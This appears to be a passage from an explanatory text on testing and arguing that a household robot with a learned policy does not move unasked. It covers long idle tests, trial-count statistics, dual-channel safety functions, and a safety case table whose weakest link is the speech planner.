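Row 6 requires the robot to stop when someone comes within one metre, so $t_2$ can be at most 0.36 seconds. The maker could measure $t_2$ with the jug empty, half full and full, the arm folded, half extended and stretched out, and the robot at three speeds. Ten stops in each of these 27 combinations give 270 measurements. If the slowest stop at full speed takes 0.4 seconds, the robot fails, even if the average is 0.3. It then needs a lower top speed or a larger distance in row 6.

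### Leaving the robot alone, then watching it in use

Most tests of stillness are very short. The simulated runs of Jang and colleagues lasted 300 steps, about 15 seconds at the usual 20 steps a second. An arm that drifted 1 mm in that time would easily count as a non-start, but at that rate it would move 1.9 metres over an eight-hour night.

Some faults appear only with time, such as when software slowly runs out of memory, a motor warms up while holding a load, or a scheduled update runs at three in the morning. The maker should therefore leave several robots switched on for weeks in furnished rooms, where a radio plays, people talk and cook nearby, and someone occasionally restarts the router. Cameras separate from the robots' own sensors should record their movement, because a faulty joint sensor that lets a robot drift would also hide the drift.

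In customers' homes, each robot should log every change of row, every monitored standstill trip and every instruction it accepts. Instructions that someone cancels within a few seconds deserve particular attention, because nobody may have given them. The robot can send counts of these events to the maker without sending audio or video.

The maker should decide in advance which robot behaviour will lead it to act, because after an accident it will be tempted to treat the accident as a one-off. For example, it could decide that if one robot moves a hot load even once without instruction, it will disable carrying hot liquids on every robot until engineers find the cause.

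### How many trials are enough

Suppose a robot has a probability $p$ of failing in each trial, and trials are independent. It passes $n$ trials in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than $p$, the maker needs enough clean trials to make such a run unlikely at that rate:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

After 200 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. If the robot goes idle 20 times a day, that rate would mean about two unrequested movements a week.

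| What the maker wants to show | Needed with no failures | Needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 trials** | 3,000 trials | 4,700 trials |
| **Fewer than 1 in 10,000** | 30,000 trials | 47,000 trials |
| **Fewer than 1 dangerous failure in a million hours** | 3 million hours | 4.7 million hours |

One robot could feasibly run 30,000 one-minute trials in three weeks without a break. Three million hours of testing would take it about 342 years. A fleet of 1,000 robots, each idle for 20 hours a day, could accumulate those hours in 150 days, but only by testing on customers. An update to the policy would also restart the count.

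Trials are often less independent than they look. Suppose the maker runs 20 trials in each of ten kitchens, and results from the same kitchen are fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.2. The 200 trials then carry only as much information as

$$\frac{200}{1 + (20 - 1) \times 0.2} \approx 42$$

independent ones, and the limit after a clean run rises from 1.5% to about 7%. Ten more kitchens would help more than another 200 trials in the same ten. Simulation can supply 30,000 trials cheaply, but they show the failure rate only in the simulator.

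One failure in a million hours is the upper limit for performance level d, the level for a protective stop. Engineers reach it without centuries of testing by using parts simple enough to analyse. Suppose a safety function has two separate channels, either of which can stop the arm, and each fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours. Showing that rate takes 300,000 clean hours, or 100 units on a test bench for 125 days. If the system checks both channels every 24 hours and stops the robot when it finds a fault, both fail between checks at a rate of about

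$$(10^{-5})^2 \times 24 = 2.4 \times 10^{-9} \text{ per hour}$$

In practice, some causes, such as overheating, disable both channels at once. If these make up 2% of failures, they add $2 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour, which far exceeds the first figure but still meets level d.

Nobody can do this calculation for a VLA policy, because the policy has no separate parts with known failure rates, and two copies given the same confusing image will probably make the same mistake. Designers therefore put a simple safety function beneath the learned policy and rely on that function for the strongest claims. Testing the policy still matters, because the safety function has to work every time the policy tries to move unasked.

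### A safety case for "the robot does not move unasked"

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. It breaks that claim into smaller claims that evidence can support, and lists what would prove each of them wrong.

"The robot does not move unasked" needs rewording first, because the defaults include movements nobody requests. After two minutes in row 1, for instance, the robot drives to its parking place. A more exact claim is that in rows 1, 2 and 5 the robot keeps still until it receives a real request or reaches a documented time limit. The case might look like this:

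| Smaller claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| **The policy can't reach the motors in these rows** | Inspection of the switch that disconnects it; stray-command tests | A second route to the motors, such as a maintenance port |
| **If the arm moves anyway, monitored standstill stops it** | Calculated failure rate; creeping-arm tests | The base rolls or the gripper opens, and nothing monitors them |
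| **The robot's record of its state is correct** | Exhaustive software tests; false sensor readings | A gripper sensor stuck on "empty" |
| **Time limits release the robot only into the documented movement** | Model checking; weeks of idling | An error in the clock after a power cut |
| **The planner accepts only real requests** | Planner benchmarks; idling among people who are talking | Overheard speech; requests that can't be carried out |

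Engineers can support the second claim to level d, and the first, third and fourth concern ordinary software and electronics that they know how to check. The last claim is the weakest because once the planner accepts a request, the safeguards against arm movement no longer apply.

The robotics planner that Yeke and colleagues tested would wrongly accept about 0.027 instructions an hour if it received ten unsuitable ones a day, even with the best prompt. That is about 27,000 times the rate allowed at level d. Most of these mistakes would be harmless, so the comparison overstates the danger, but it shows how little the safety argument can rely on the planner. The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) prohibits safety-critical uses in which a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or damage property.

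The robot could announce each task and wait for a "yes". If it wrongly hears a "yes" one time in a hundred, wrong starts fall to about one every five months. This is a large improvement for the household, but the rate is still about 270 times that at level d. A physical start button would support a much stronger claim, but people would have to walk over to the robot whenever they wanted something. The maker could require the button only for tasks with hot, sharp or heavy objects, and accept speech for the rest. The safety case would then contain two claims of different strengths, and the maker should not use the evidence for one to support the other.
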